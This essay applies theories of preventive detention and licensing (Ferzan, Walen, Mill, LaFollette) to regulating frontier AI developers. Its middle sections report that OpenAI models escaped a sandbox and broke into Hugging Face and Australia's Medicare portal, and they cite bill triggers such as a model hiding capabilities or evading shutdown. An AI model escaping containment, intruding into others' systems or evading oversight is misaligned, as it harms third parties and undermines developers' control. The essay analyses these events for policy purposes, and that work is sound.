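The Supreme Court's decisions do not consistently follow Morse's rule. In *Salerno* (1987), the Court classed pretrial detention as regulation and upheld the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which lets a federal court hold an arrested person until trial if the government proves that he is dangerous to others. Such a person may be sane and has not been convicted. *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey* (1996) objects that classing detention as regulation sets aside the limits on punishment and leaves the limits on regulation unclear.

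In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson finds some of those limits in the details of the law. An arrested person was entitled to a prompt hearing, only the acutely dangerous could be detained, and speedy-trial rules capped how long detention could last. She thinks the Court approved the scheme because it was narrow in these ways, not because people awaiting trial have weaker rights than other people.

Mayson supports this reading with *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). A court had found Foucha not guilty by reason of insanity, and Louisiana had committed him to a psychiatric hospital. He recovered, but the hospital's committee believed he was still dangerous, and Louisiana wanted to keep him. The Supreme Court ruled against the state. Law & Liberty summarises the decision as holding that the commitment could not outlast the illness, which would support Morse's view. But as Mayson points out, the majority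 compared Louisiana's scheme with the one in *Salerno* and objected that Foucha's detention was indefinite and that the scheme lacked comparable safeguards. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that a state might still confine such a person if it tailored the detention to a pressing danger. The majority depended on her vote, so Mayson's reading is the safer one.

*Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) concerned a law that allowed Kansas to detain sex offenders indefinitely after their prison sentences. Hendricks admitted that he could not control his behaviour. The Court upheld his detention, partly because it was civil and so did not punish him twice for one crime, and partly because the law covered only people who could not control their dangerousness. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002) the Court explained that the state must show that a person has serious difficulty controlling their behaviour, but need not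 prove a total lack of control.

The American Psychiatric Association had warned years before that the line between an irresistible impulse and one that a person merely fails to resist is no sharper than the line between twilight and dusk. Corrado, in *Responsibility and Control*, thinks lack of control is a coherent idea but objects to how states have used it. On the traditional view, a state may punish people who understand and control what they do, and may detain but not punish those who lack either capacity. Kansas punished Hendricks as if he had control, then detained him on the ground that he lacked it. Meanwhile, by Corrado's count, the number of states that recognised lack of control in their insanity defences fell from 30 in 1980 to 15 by 2004. Morse calls the detention of sex offenders under laws like Kansas's punishment by other means.

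These decisions give a government limited support for acting against an AI developer with a clean record. The Court did not require fault, but all three men were already under the authority of the criminal courts when the state detained them. Government lawyers might respond that a company under investigation has weaker rights. The Court did say in *Maryland v. King* (2013) and *Riley v. California* (2014) that people under arrest have "diminished expectations of privacy". Yet in *King* the majority carefully justified DNA swabs by the need to identify arrestees, and in *Riley* the Court stopped the police from searching arrestees' phones without a warrant. Mayson concludes that a charge entitles the state to do what the proceedings require, and otherwise leaves the defendant's rights as they were. On that view, an investigation might justify an order to preserve a model's records but not,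 by itself, an order to withdraw the model.

### Forfeiting the right to be left alone

Morse's rule leaves a state unable to do much about a sane and dangerous person who has not yet committed a crime. In *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, the law professor Kimberly Ferzan (2011) notes that legislators have filled this gap by creating offences of early preparation, so that courts can imprison people who deserve little or no punishment. She proposes another ground for stopping dangerous people, which she calls liability to preventive interference. A person becomes liable in this sense when his own culpable conduct makes him lose the right not to be stopped.

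*Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence* (Ferzan, 2014) explains the idea with two cases of self-defence. In one, a man points a gun at someone and says he is going to kill him. In the other, from Nozick, the defender is trapped at the bottom of a well, and an enemy pushes a fat man down on top of him. The falling man will survive but will crush the defender, who can save himself only by disintegrating the man with a ray gun. Philosophers disagree about whether he may fire. The falling man has done nothing to lose his rights, so if the defender may fire, it is because nobody can fairly ask him to put the other man's life before his own. The gunman, however, has lost rights by choosing to present himself as a threat, so he cannot complain that his bullet might have missed or that he might have changed his mind.

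Ferzan therefore holds that a culpable aggressor cannot object, as Richard Roe could, that nobody knows what he would have done. She claims only that he has no more ground to complain when officials stop him than when his victim does, and not that the state acts in self-defence.

She sets two conditions. The person must, without an excuse, intend harm or be willing to run an unjustified risk of it, and he must have done something to carry out his plan. Without the second condition, the police could interfere with people for what they were thinking. A fact-finder would decide whether the person met both conditions and still planned to go ahead. An agency would then supervise him in ways designed to prevent that particular crime, and would stop once someone showed that he had given up the intention.

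Ferzan describes the British control orders of 2005 to show how far supervision could go. They let the Home Secretary restrict what a terrorism suspect owned, where he worked, whom he met and when he left his home. She does not recommend copying them, and she would not let a minister decide on reasonable suspicion, as the British law did. In *Danger*, Alexander and Ferzan extend the argument to preventive restrictions of liberty in general. The broader argument is easier to apply to a company, since an agency could limit a developer's computing power or choice of customers without locking anyone up.

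Much depends on what counts as an unjustified risk. Deciding that requires weighing the danger against the value of the activity, as Feinberg's rule requires, and well-informed people disagree widely about how dangerous AI models are. One could also ask why a state should not simply punish a person who has acted on a guilty purpose. Ferzan answers that first steps may deserve only a light penalty, while stopping the person may take much heavier restraint. But then desert no longer limits the restraint, and the person has to rely on the agency to end it when the danger is over.

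### Losing the benefit of the doubt

Alec Walen sets a stricter standard for when the state may treat someone as a future criminal. He holds that the state must presume responsible people will obey the law. This presumption is a form of respect, so officials wrong a person by withholding it, even if their forecast is accurate. Walen allows them to act on a forecast only when the harm is imminent and there is no alternative. If the police can watch a dangerous man and will probably be able to arrest him for an attempt before he hurts anyone, they must leave him free until then.

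But people can lose the presumption. In *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, Walen (2011) argues that losing it can be part of a just punishment, just as losing liberty can. For long-term detention, Walen requires a conviction for a very serious crime or for a string of serious ones. Suppose a court sends a man to prison for ten years and removes the presumption for fifteen. After the ten years, the state may keep detaining him for the next five if he is dangerous. Then he gets the presumption back.

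Under Ferzan's theory, a person loses protection because of what he is doing now and recovers it when he stops. Under Walen's, he loses it because of an offence a court has convicted him of, for a period the court has fixed. Walen's version is harder for officials to abuse, but it cannot prevent a catastrophe that is the person's first offence.

Walen's account also has difficulty explaining why the offender deserves the extra detention. Two men might commit the same crime and receive the same sentence, including the same loss of the presumption. If only one seems dangerous after ten years, he stays locked up while the other goes home. Walen can say that both deserved to be exposed to detention, but only a forecast explains why one is detained and the other is not.

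### Restraint without fault

The philosophers Gregg Caruso and Derk Pereboom would do without blame. They doubt that anyone has the kind of free will needed to deserve suffering simply for what he did, and they compare detaining dangerous people to quarantine. Elzein (2025) reports in *Crime, Public Health, and Inhumane Objectivity* that Caruso's policy proposals are mainly about the causes of crime, such as poverty, homelessness and poor mental health care. Someone who believes in free will can also use the quarantine comparison, since nearly everyone accepts that a state may quarantine a blameless carrier of a deadly disease. Like the man falling down the well, the carrier has forfeited nothing, but others cannot fairly be expected to bear the danger.

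Many people object that this treats a human being as a hazard, like a gas leak. Elzein replies that the objection confuses two kinds of responsibility. One would make a person deserve blame. The other, "taken responsibility", is a sincere commitment to do something in future, which people can make without being to blame for anything. A driver who hits a pedestrian through no fault of her own can take responsibility for making amends. A child can take responsibility for feeding the hamster, although nobody thinks the child would deserve to suffer for forgetting. Elzein argues that people feel dehumanised when others needlessly deny them the ability or the chance to take responsibility in this second sense.

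If she is right, the content of an order matters more than whether it mentions fault. An official treats a developer's staff as people who can solve the problem by telling them what is wrong with their model and letting them repair it and apply again, but not by withdrawing the model without giving reasons or a chance to reapply.

Some critics of preventive detention accept quarantine without much thought. *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019) rejects six arguments that detaining offenders beyond their deserved punishment is always worse in some respect than quarantine. One argument is that detention carries a greater stigma, but people with HIV have also suffered severe stigma, some of it moral. Another is that quarantine protects the public more, but health officials sometimes confine everyone in an affected area, including people who have been nowhere near an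 infected person. The paper sets forfeiture aside, so its comparison does not count against Ferzan or Walen. The comparison could also make readers more suspicious of quarantine rather than less suspicious of detention.

The main weakness of the quarantine model is that it has few built-in limits. Good conduct cannot protect a person from quarantine, because quarantine is not a response to conduct. Doctors can usually test for an infection, and most infections pass, but nobody has an equally reliable test for a dangerous AI model, and such a model does not become safe with time. Limits therefore have to come from elsewhere. One candidate is Nozick's principle of compensation, which best suits cases like this one, where the person under restraint has done nothing wrong.

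### Applying the theories to AI developers

The theories give different answers for the three companies.

| Theory | Careful company | Company that skips its tests | OpenAI after the break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert or disease (Morse) | No ground for anything as oppressive as confinement | Punishment, if the law requires the tests | Punishment for any crime, and nothing beyond it |
| Forfeiture by present conduct (Ferzan) | No ground | Restraint until the company runs the tests | Depends on what its staff knew and did |
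| Forfeiture by conviction (Walen) | Only if harm is imminent and nothing else would work | The same, until a court convicts it of a serious crime | The same, until a court convicts it of a serious crime |
| Quarantine | Restraint, if the danger is great enough | Restraint on the same terms as the careful company | Restraint, with better evidence of danger |

Quarantine is the only theory that readily supports restraining the careful company. An official could bring the company under Ferzan's theory by sending it a warning and calling it reckless if it goes ahead, but only if the warning contains something that ought to change a reasonable developer's mind, such as a test result the company had not seen. Otherwise officials could make any developer culpable just by disagreeing with it.

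Walen's exception may cover the release of a model that anyone can download, because nobody can get the copies back. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, so officials have an alternative to stopping the release in advance. The harm from a downloadable model may be years away, and in that sense it is not imminent. But the reason to wait for imminence is that other options usually remain open in the meantime, and they do not once people have copies of the model.

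Ferzan's theory suits the reckless company much better. Suppose its staff are halfway through testing whether the model can help someone make a dangerous virus. The early results are alarming, so the managers cancel the remaining tests and announce a release date. They know of a serious risk, have no good reason to take it, and have acted, so the company can no longer complain that the model might have turned out harmless. An order forbidding release until the company finishes the tests would fit the theory closely, because the company could end the restraint by stopping the conduct that justified it.

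A company may skip a test without being reckless, because it found the test useless or because the model is too weak to be worth testing. Breaking its own safety policy is evidence that a company is reckless, but if officials stopped every company that did so, companies would promise less in their policies.

Quarantine applies equally to a reckless company and a careful one if their models are equally dangerous, so officials may need to stop both. The careful company has a claim to compensation if the order disadvantages it in Nozick's sense, but the reckless company has forfeited that claim.

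Ferzan's ground has its own drawback, because officials who rely on it have to accuse someone. In *Allenet de Ribemont v. France*, a case Ferzan discusses, senior French police officers told the press before any trial that a man was an accomplice to murder, and the European Court of Human Rights held that they had infringed the presumption of innocence. American courts give the presumption much less force. Even so, an official who publicly calls a developer reckless may do it lasting damage. An official can avoid accusing anyone by saying only that a model is unsafe.

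OpenAI's case is harder because its systems had already been involved in security breaches. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off research environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) reports that the models acted autonomously and that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". In June, an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

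OpenAI therefore cannot say, as the careful company can, that its models have never intruded on anyone. Hugging Face and the Australian government may have claims against it for what has already happened, and those claims do not depend on a theory of prevention. The break-ins also matter to the case for restraint in two separate ways. They are evidence that the models are dangerous, which supports quarantining them whoever was at fault. They may also show that OpenAI has forfeited its right to be left alone, but that depends on the people who ran the models.

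If the models acted without instructions, OpenAI is more like the owner of an escaped dog than like a burglar, and an owner is more to blame if the dog bites someone and then escapes again through the same hole in the fence. Likewise, if OpenAI's staff knew about the Medicare breach before the Hugging Face break-in and left the same weakness in place, they probably meet Ferzan's condition of willingness to run an unjustified risk. If they learned of the breach later, or had taken reasonable steps to fix the weakness, they probably do not. The Australian government's late discovery does not establish when OpenAI knew, since the company may also have found out late. But if the company knew in June and kept quiet, it left others unable to protect themselves, which would count against it separately.

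OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which is at least a start on taking responsibility in Elzein's sense. Officials have a practical reason to give credit for that, because if a company loses the right to operate over its own report, the next company will be slower to report.

Walen's theory would require a conviction before the state could stop a developer. Breaking into computers is a crime in many countries, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent, and a break-in by a model does not show that anyone at the company intended it. A developer whose models repeatedly misbehaved might therefore keep the benefit of the doubt indefinitely, as long as nobody there intended the misbehaviour. This is a serious gap when the danger comes from a product that can act by itself.

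*Hendricks* does not provide a ground for stopping a company whose model keeps escaping. Like Hendricks, the company understands a danger that it cannot control, but it can switch off its model, whereas he could not get rid of his impulses. The company remains responsible for choosing to run the model, so the threat of a penalty can still influence what it does.

Sometimes the threat of legal penalties will be too weak to deter a developer. Corrado reports a proposal by the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin to base detention on whether a person can be deterred, and objects that it would justify indefinite detention for hardened criminals and accused terrorists. A company can be hard to deter because it could not pay for the damage anyway. A regulator could restrain such a company because of its finances, without judging its character. But this ground applies more strongly to a careful start-up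 than to a reckless large company, and it supports requiring insurance better than it supports a ban.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of the US House of Representatives unveiled in July 2026, appears to follow the quarantine model. The possible triggers that Politico lists include attempts by a model to hide its capabilities or evade shutdown, conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, and loss of control. These triggers depend on what a model does or causes, not on whether the developer was careless, so a careful developer could also receive an order.

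### Whether companies hold these rights

Much of the case against preventive detention does not apply when the state restrains a company instead of a person. Nobody can put a company in prison, and a company has no dignity for officials to insult by not presuming it will behave well. Walen's presumption is owed to autonomous moral agents. A company can make decisions and answer for them in court, but distrusting it hardly seems to wrong the company itself.

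The people behind a developer do have liberties at stake. Founders may lose their business and years of work, researchers may lose the chance to pursue a line of inquiry, and users may lose a tool they rely on. Nearly all of these losses are smaller than the loss of physical freedom that theories of preventive detention address, so they should require less justification. But an order that forbade a named researcher to work on frontier models anywhere would resemble a British control order, and the researcher could reasonably insist on a ground as strong as Ferzan's or Walen's.

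Ferzan's theory is harder to apply to a company, because guilty knowledge can be scattered among its employees. An engineer may know that a test went badly while the executive who approves the release does not. If officials must find one person who both knew of the danger and made the decision, companies will have a reason to keep their executives ignorant. But if officials may combine what different employees knew, they can find a company culpable even when every individual acted in good faith. A middle course is to look at how the company makes decisions. Managers who keep bad test results from reaching them are willing to take the risk those results would have revealed.

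In one respect, restraining a company is easier to justify than restraining a person. Walen discusses a proposal by the philosopher Douglas Husak to let the criminal law detain people for traits that predict future danger, provided that the traits are under their control. This is alarming when applied to individuals, who cannot easily change their temperament even if it is in some sense up to them. Poor security is a fairer reason to restrain a company than a bad temper is to restrain a person, because a company can change its security procedures or hire more safety staff in a matter of months.

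But a company can also change to escape restrictions. Ferzan would end supervision once the person has abandoned the harmful intention, and a company might claim to have done so by replacing its chief executive. A company that had lost the benefit of the doubt through a conviction might sell its models to a new company with no convictions. An order against a company would therefore have to cover the model and the people who control it, even if they move to another company.

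Under a theory of forfeiture, a reckless company gives up its own right to complain, but it cannot give up the rights of its users, such as a hospital that uses its model to read scans. The hospital is a bystander, so officials need a separate reason for harming it, just as someone who shoots at an attacker needs a separate reason for endangering a passer-by. In an emergency, the danger may be reason enough. Otherwise, the state ought to give users time to switch to another model, or let them keep the safe functions while it blocks the dangerous ones.

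Companies can also object to being singled out without good reason. Walen describes the legal theorist Klaus Günther's worry that preventive laws divide good citizens from bad ones, so that the majority stops imagining itself in the other group's place. Walen answers that the complaint is sound if the group is, say, a religious minority, but much weaker if it consists of people who do threaten the rights of others. A company can make the same complaint without claiming any human dignity, because its owners and staff suffer when an official favours a rival. To answer it, officials need to identify a difference in danger or conduct between the company they stopped and the competitor they left alone. If both companies' models are equally dangerous and both have been equally careful, the state has no ground for stopping only one, though it may have a ground for restraining both.

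## Deciding whether everyone should need a licence

A legislature could restrain both companies by requiring a licence from everyone who wants to train or release a frontier model. Officials would not have to accuse either company of anything. Each would apply, as a learner driver does, and could end the restraint by meeting terms the legislature had published in advance.

Every careful company the rule covers could still complain. It would have trained its model safely without a licence, and now it must pay for tests, wait for a decision and perhaps lose customers, all because some other company might be careless.

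### Whether a general rule answers the complaint

Frederick Schauer thinks lawyers are too suspicious of prevention as such, and he doubted that detention before a crime is always worse than punishment after it. His essay *The Ubiquity of Prevention* argues that prevention is common in ordinary law and that a functioning society could hardly avoid it. Schauer and Zeckhauser's *Regulation by generalization* (2007) gives the example of speed limits, which apply even to drivers who could safely go faster. Another example is minimum ages, which bar a fifteen-year-old from driving even if he can prove that he is more responsible than the typical twenty-year-old. Anyone who takes more than $10,000 in cash into or out of the United States must also report it. Carrying the money is lawful, but people who do so are more likely than other travellers to be laundering money or trafficking drugs.

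Every rule of this kind catches some harmless people, and courts have sometimes struck rules down for that reason. In 1961 New York's highest court struck down a law against selling magazines without their covers. Retailers could return the covers of unsold copies for a refund, so selling a coverless magazine was usually a sign of fraud, but it could be innocent. In 1973 the US Supreme Court rejected a University of Connecticut rule that charged students the higher non-resident fee for their whole degree if they had lived outside the state at any time in the year before they enrolled. The university gave them no chance to prove that they had really moved. Two years later the Court abandoned this reasoning, because nearly all legislation classifies people imprecisely.

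Schauer and Zeckhauser are right that the law could not do without such rules, but this does not make any particular rule fair. Justice Marshall's curfew for the unemployed would also be a general rule. Licensing is easier to defend than the curfew or the Connecticut rule because it gives each applicant a chance to prove its case, which the students lacked. A ban treats every frontier model as too dangerous, whatever its developer can prove, while a licensing authority has to consider the evidence. Walen's objection that Schauer treats choices as probabilities is much weaker here, because the authority can assess whether a company knows how to do the work safely without predicting whether it will choose to do wrong.

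Schauer and Zeckhauser also observe that people seem more comfortable with rules based on probability when the rules apply to institutions. A factory may have to pay a pollution charge because of a high reading at a monitoring station downstream, although another source might have caused it. An institution that deals with the regulator repeatedly will gain from some errors and lose from others. This is a fair answer to a large developer that releases one model after another, but a start-up that loses its only product to a faulty test will not survive to benefit from a later error.

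A law's generality also normally protects people, because legislators who restrict everyone restrict themselves and their voters. Most people who vote for driving tests, for example, have to pass one. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects frontier AI governance to focus on five to ten of the largest companies in the world. A law requiring "everyone" to have a licence would therefore apply to companies that legislators could list by name. Legislators need a good reason to license this activity when they leave so many others unlicensed.

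### Mill on the sale of poisons

Mill thought that governments abuse their power to prevent crime far more easily than their power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. He still accepted that governments should take precautions. His main example in *On Liberty* is the sale of poisons, which murderers want but other people need for lawful purposes.

Mill thought that a law requiring a warning label would infringe nobody's liberty, since no buyer can wish not to know that a substance is poisonous. But he rejected a law requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because it would make it "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain poison for a legitimate use. He preferred a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, exactly what was sold and how much, and the buyer's answer when asked what it was for.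 If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. Honest buyers could get poison almost as easily as before, but a murderer would know that the police could trace him.

A register works through fear of punishment, so it does little to stop a buyer who doesn't expect to survive or care about being caught. Mill could accept this weakness because a poisoner with a bottle of arsenic can kill only a limited number of people. A developer's records would be poor protection against a model that could help someone kill thousands, though they might be adequate for one that could help someone commit credit card fraud.

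Mill also objected to the certificate on the buyer's behalf. He held that restrictions on the sale of poison are objectionable because they infringe the buyer's liberty, not the producer's or seller's. By the same reasoning, a doctor or programmer who wants to use a withheld model has a better complaint than the company that wants to sell it.

John Stuart Mill supported some licences. He would have let only people known or vouched for as respectable sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and he would have withdrawn the licence if breaches of the peace kept happening because the keeper allowed them or couldn't prevent them. But he opposed limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, since this inconveniences every drinker because some of them drink too much.

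A quota on frontier licences would face a similar objection. Rabinowitz's proposal to cap the total risk from an activity might require a quota, and an authority could then turn away a competent developer because others had used up the allowance. That developer could do nothing to qualify. An important part of the case for licensing is that applicants can meet the terms, so a state that imposes a quota needs a further justification and perhaps owes compensation to those it turns away.

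### LaFollette's three conditions

LaFollette (1980) argues in *Licensing Parents* that an activity is a candidate for licensing if it could seriously harm others and doing it safely requires competence. If there is also a reasonably reliable way to find out who is competent, he argues, the state should, all things considered, license it. Driving and surgery meet all three conditions.

LaFollette argues that raising children also meets the conditions for requiring a licence. By the count he gives, parents physically abused or neglected more than half a million American children each year, and states already investigate people who want to adopt. He admits that refusing a licence to someone who has never mistreated a child is prior restraint, meaning restraint before any wrongdoing, but considers it mild compared with preventive detention because the person keeps every other liberty and should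 be able to reapply easily and repeatedly. The test also only has to exclude very bad parents, not identify good ones.

He thought researchers could develop such a test, though he did not claim that one existed. At Nashville General Hospital, researchers had used a short interview to place 20 per cent of parents in a high-risk group. A year later, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among the low-risk parents.

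This result would be a weak basis for refusing licences. Suppose the hospital interviews 1,000 families and places 200 in the high-risk group. If 2 per cent of the other 800 families have a breakdown (an illustrative figure, not one from the study), that is 16 families. At four times the rate, 8 per cent of the high-risk families would have one, which is also 16. An authority that refused all 200 would prevent half the breakdowns but wrongly refuse 184 families.

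LaFollette's account of rights is also open to question. He says people have a right to drive if they are competent, but a right to practise medicine only if they are "demonstrably competent". A good parent who panics in the licensing interview is competent but has not demonstrated it. Critics of parental licensing argue that a competent parent already has a right to raise her child and that refusing her a licence violates it. This argument is persuasive for parents, who have a great deal to lose, but less so for companies, whose interest in releasing a model is much weaker.

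De Wispelaere and Weinstock (2012) argue that LaFollette can avoid the problems with his proposal only by revising it until the licence is effectively obsolete. An AI licence could become obsolete too, if officials who did not trust their own tests approved every company that filled in the forms. Developers would bear the cost of a licence, and the public would get little more protection than Mill's register offers.

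### Whether frontier models meet the conditions

The potential for serious harm is the easiest of the three conditions to establish, at least for some kinds of harm. OpenAI's models have already broken into other organisations' computers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) finds that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already done considerable damage, and says that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. LaFollette's condition requires only potential harm, so it can be met despite this uncertainty.

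Frontier AI also requires competence. For a licence, the most important skills are keeping a model secure and finding out what it can do, but it is hard to decide where to set the standard. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models, and a company at the third level could probably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee from stealing one. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached that level. A licensing authority that required it that year would have had to refuse every applicant, which would have amounted to a ban.

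The hardest condition to meet is a reliable test. LaFollette suggested testing a large number of parents, following them for years and seeing which test results predicted abuse. Nobody can do the same for frontier models because there are too few of them, each new one differs from earlier ones, and researchers cannot responsibly release dangerous models to see which ones cause a catastrophe. Belfield notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after people start using it.

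Many governments would struggle to apply even a good test. Qiao and colleagues assessed the arrangements 24 countries had in place by the end of August 2026 and found most countries fairly well organised but weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for tasks such as controlling how companies deploy their models.

LaFollette could fairly reply that the test only has to be moderately reliable and pick out the worst cases. Testers who see a model break into a well-defended computer know that it can, but they learn less when it fails, since someone else might find a better way to use it. So current tests are better at justifying refusing a licence than at showing that a model is safe. Officials can also check some things without predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether the company guards the model against theft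 and can withdraw it quickly. A licence based mainly on such checks would come much closer to meeting LaFollette's third condition than one that certified models as safe.

### From application to revocation

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Later proposals describe how licensing might work.

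The law first has to say who must apply for a licence. Most proposals base this on the amount of computation used to train a model, and Belfield describes 10<sup>26</sup> operations as having become the standard threshold by 2024. Such a threshold is a generalisation of the kind Schauer defends. It will catch some huge but harmless models and miss some smaller dangerous ones, but a company can tell before it starts training whether the rule applies.

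Next, the company tells the government about the training run it is planning. In Belfield's scheme it might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its plans for testing. Regulators might eventually have to approve each run, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes that developers make the safety case for release before they begin development, though much of it would have to be guesswork at that stage.

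The authority needs to know that nobody is carrying out a large training run in secret. Under one proposal that Belfield reports, an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

When the model is ready, independent testers examine it and the authority decides whether the company may release it. Belfield calls this stage "release gate regulation". If the results are unsatisfactory, the authority can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, so a refusal need not be final.

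*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that the authority could suspend or revoke a certificate after a serious incident, or if its supporting evidence proved wrong or incomplete, the system changed beyond what the authority had approved, or regulators changed their thresholds. A developer that lost its certificate for supplying false evidence would have little to complain about, but one that had met every term and lost it because the rules changed would have a better complaint. The second developer should have time to adapt, unless the change responded to an urgent danger.

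Chips could also enforce the licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would block very large training runs without a valid digital licence. The licence would expire after a set time, so the authority could revoke it by not issuing another. If the chips needed a licence for any use, the authority could shut them off remotely. This would be very effective, but officials could shut a company down by letting its licence expire, without giving a reason. An expiry date is fair only if the authority must decide on renewals before the licence runs out and explain its refusals.

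By autumn 2026, American law did not require every AI developer to have a licence, although federal officials had begun to give a kind of unofficial approval. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in the House of Representatives in June, that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. These measures resemble Mill's register, because they create a record and leave the developer free to act.

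According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft by Senate negotiators would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A power to block models is not in itself a licensing scheme. If developers can release a model unless officials object, officials need a reason to single out that model, which they would not need if every developer had to hold a licence.

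### Aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors

Writers who favour licensing frontier AI often point to industries where the United States already requires approval. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

| | What the authority examines | Who must make the case | How long it takes |
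|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The design, and then the manufacturer's ability to build copies that match it | The manufacturer | About five years for the Boeing 737 MAX |
| Drugs | Results of trials on patients, for a stated use | The drug company | Years of trials, then a review that the FDA aims to finish in six to ten months |
| Reactors | The design, the site and the operator's safety plans | The company that wants to build or run the plant | Almost four years for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, licensed in 2012 |

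In all three industries the applicant has to show that the product is safe. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, Vermeule uses drugs and nuclear power to illustrate strict precautionary principles, under which uncertainty counts against whoever proposes something new. This is reasonable when the applicant can remove the uncertainty, as a drug company can by running a trial. If nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, no applicant could get a licence under the same rule, however careful they were. Developers should have to run the tests that exist, but a state that wants proof beyond them should openly propose a ban.

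The licensing systems for aircraft, drugs and reactors each fit AI imperfectly. The FAA needs to certify production because a factory may build a good design badly. Copies of a model are identical, but customers connect them to new tools or retrain them, so the system people use may differ from the one that was tested. The FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular illness, but a general-purpose model has no particular use for which to weigh them. Reactors are the best comparison for a licence to train, because a reactor can endanger people before its operator sells any electricity, just as a model can escape before it has any customers.

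The aircraft example also shows the danger of trusting a long review too much. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators would probably rely at least as heavily on AI companies' expertise.

### Making developers pay afterwards

Instead of requiring licences, a state could leave developers free to act and make them pay for any harm they cause. Under this after-the-fact liability, nobody has to predict harm, and a careful company whose model does no damage owes nothing and needs no permission.

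Much of the law this would require already exists. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that American developers already have a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. In one of their examples, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's defences and spreads to millions of machines, and the company may be liable for not containing it. Courts could also hold developers strictly liable, which means they would have to pay for the harm however careful they had been, as people who store explosives in a town do. But judges are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities.

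Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a broader case for relying on general law. Inventions from the printing press to the lift have caused wonder and then fear, and legislators have responded with special rules that soon went out of date. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, while a judge can wait and decide a case on its facts. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that courts can adapt better than regulators in some respects. They add that liability gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require, because obeying a regulation usually does not protect them from being sued.

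The weaknesses of liability matter most where the danger is greatest. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out that the thief used AI, let alone which company's model it was. A lawsuit can take years or decades, and a court cannot collect more money than a company has.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If spending $1 billion on safety would halve the risk, it would reduce the expected damage to the public by $5 billion but the company's expected loss by only $50 million. Even if every victim were certain to win in court, the threat of being sued would not make the spending worthwhile for the company.

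Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents. If a start-up worth $5 million might do $50 million of damage, an insurer could cover the difference, and it would probably inspect the start-up's safety measures first. But no insurer could cover $10 trillion of damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability is a useful addition to regulation but cannot replace it.

Their argument also supports licensing only for some harms. Where companies or their insurers can pay for the damage, and victims can prove who caused it, liability restrains fewer harmless people than licensing does and should come first. The case for licensing is strongest for harms so large that nobody could pay for them. A scheme that also covered minor chatbot errors would need some other defence.

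### Large firms, delay and models that nobody releases

Dickinson's most serious objection to special rules for technology is regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to control the regulation. A few established companies gain from a badly designed rule, while its costs are spread thinly over the public, so the companies have far more reason to lobby. Sam Altman, the head of a leading AI company, called for licences in 2023. He may have been sincere, but a licence could also keep out his competitors.

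Belfield replies that a computation threshold would spare small companies, because none of them can afford a frontier training run. Complying would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. This is a good answer for a ten-person start-up, but a weaker one for a company that is just rich enough to compete and has to deal with officials who learned the business from its larger rivals. It also depends on training remaining expensive, as Belfield acknowledges. If better methods let a small company train a dangerous model cheaply, the state would have to either lower the threshold, which would burden small companies, or leave the model unregulated.

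A regulator is harder to capture if it has its own source of expertise. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on AI regulation in Britain, suggests an independent regulator for frontier companies, advised by the government's AI Security Institute, which would remain a separate body. Published licence terms and a rule against quotas would also help, because an established company could not argue that the market already had enough licensed developers.

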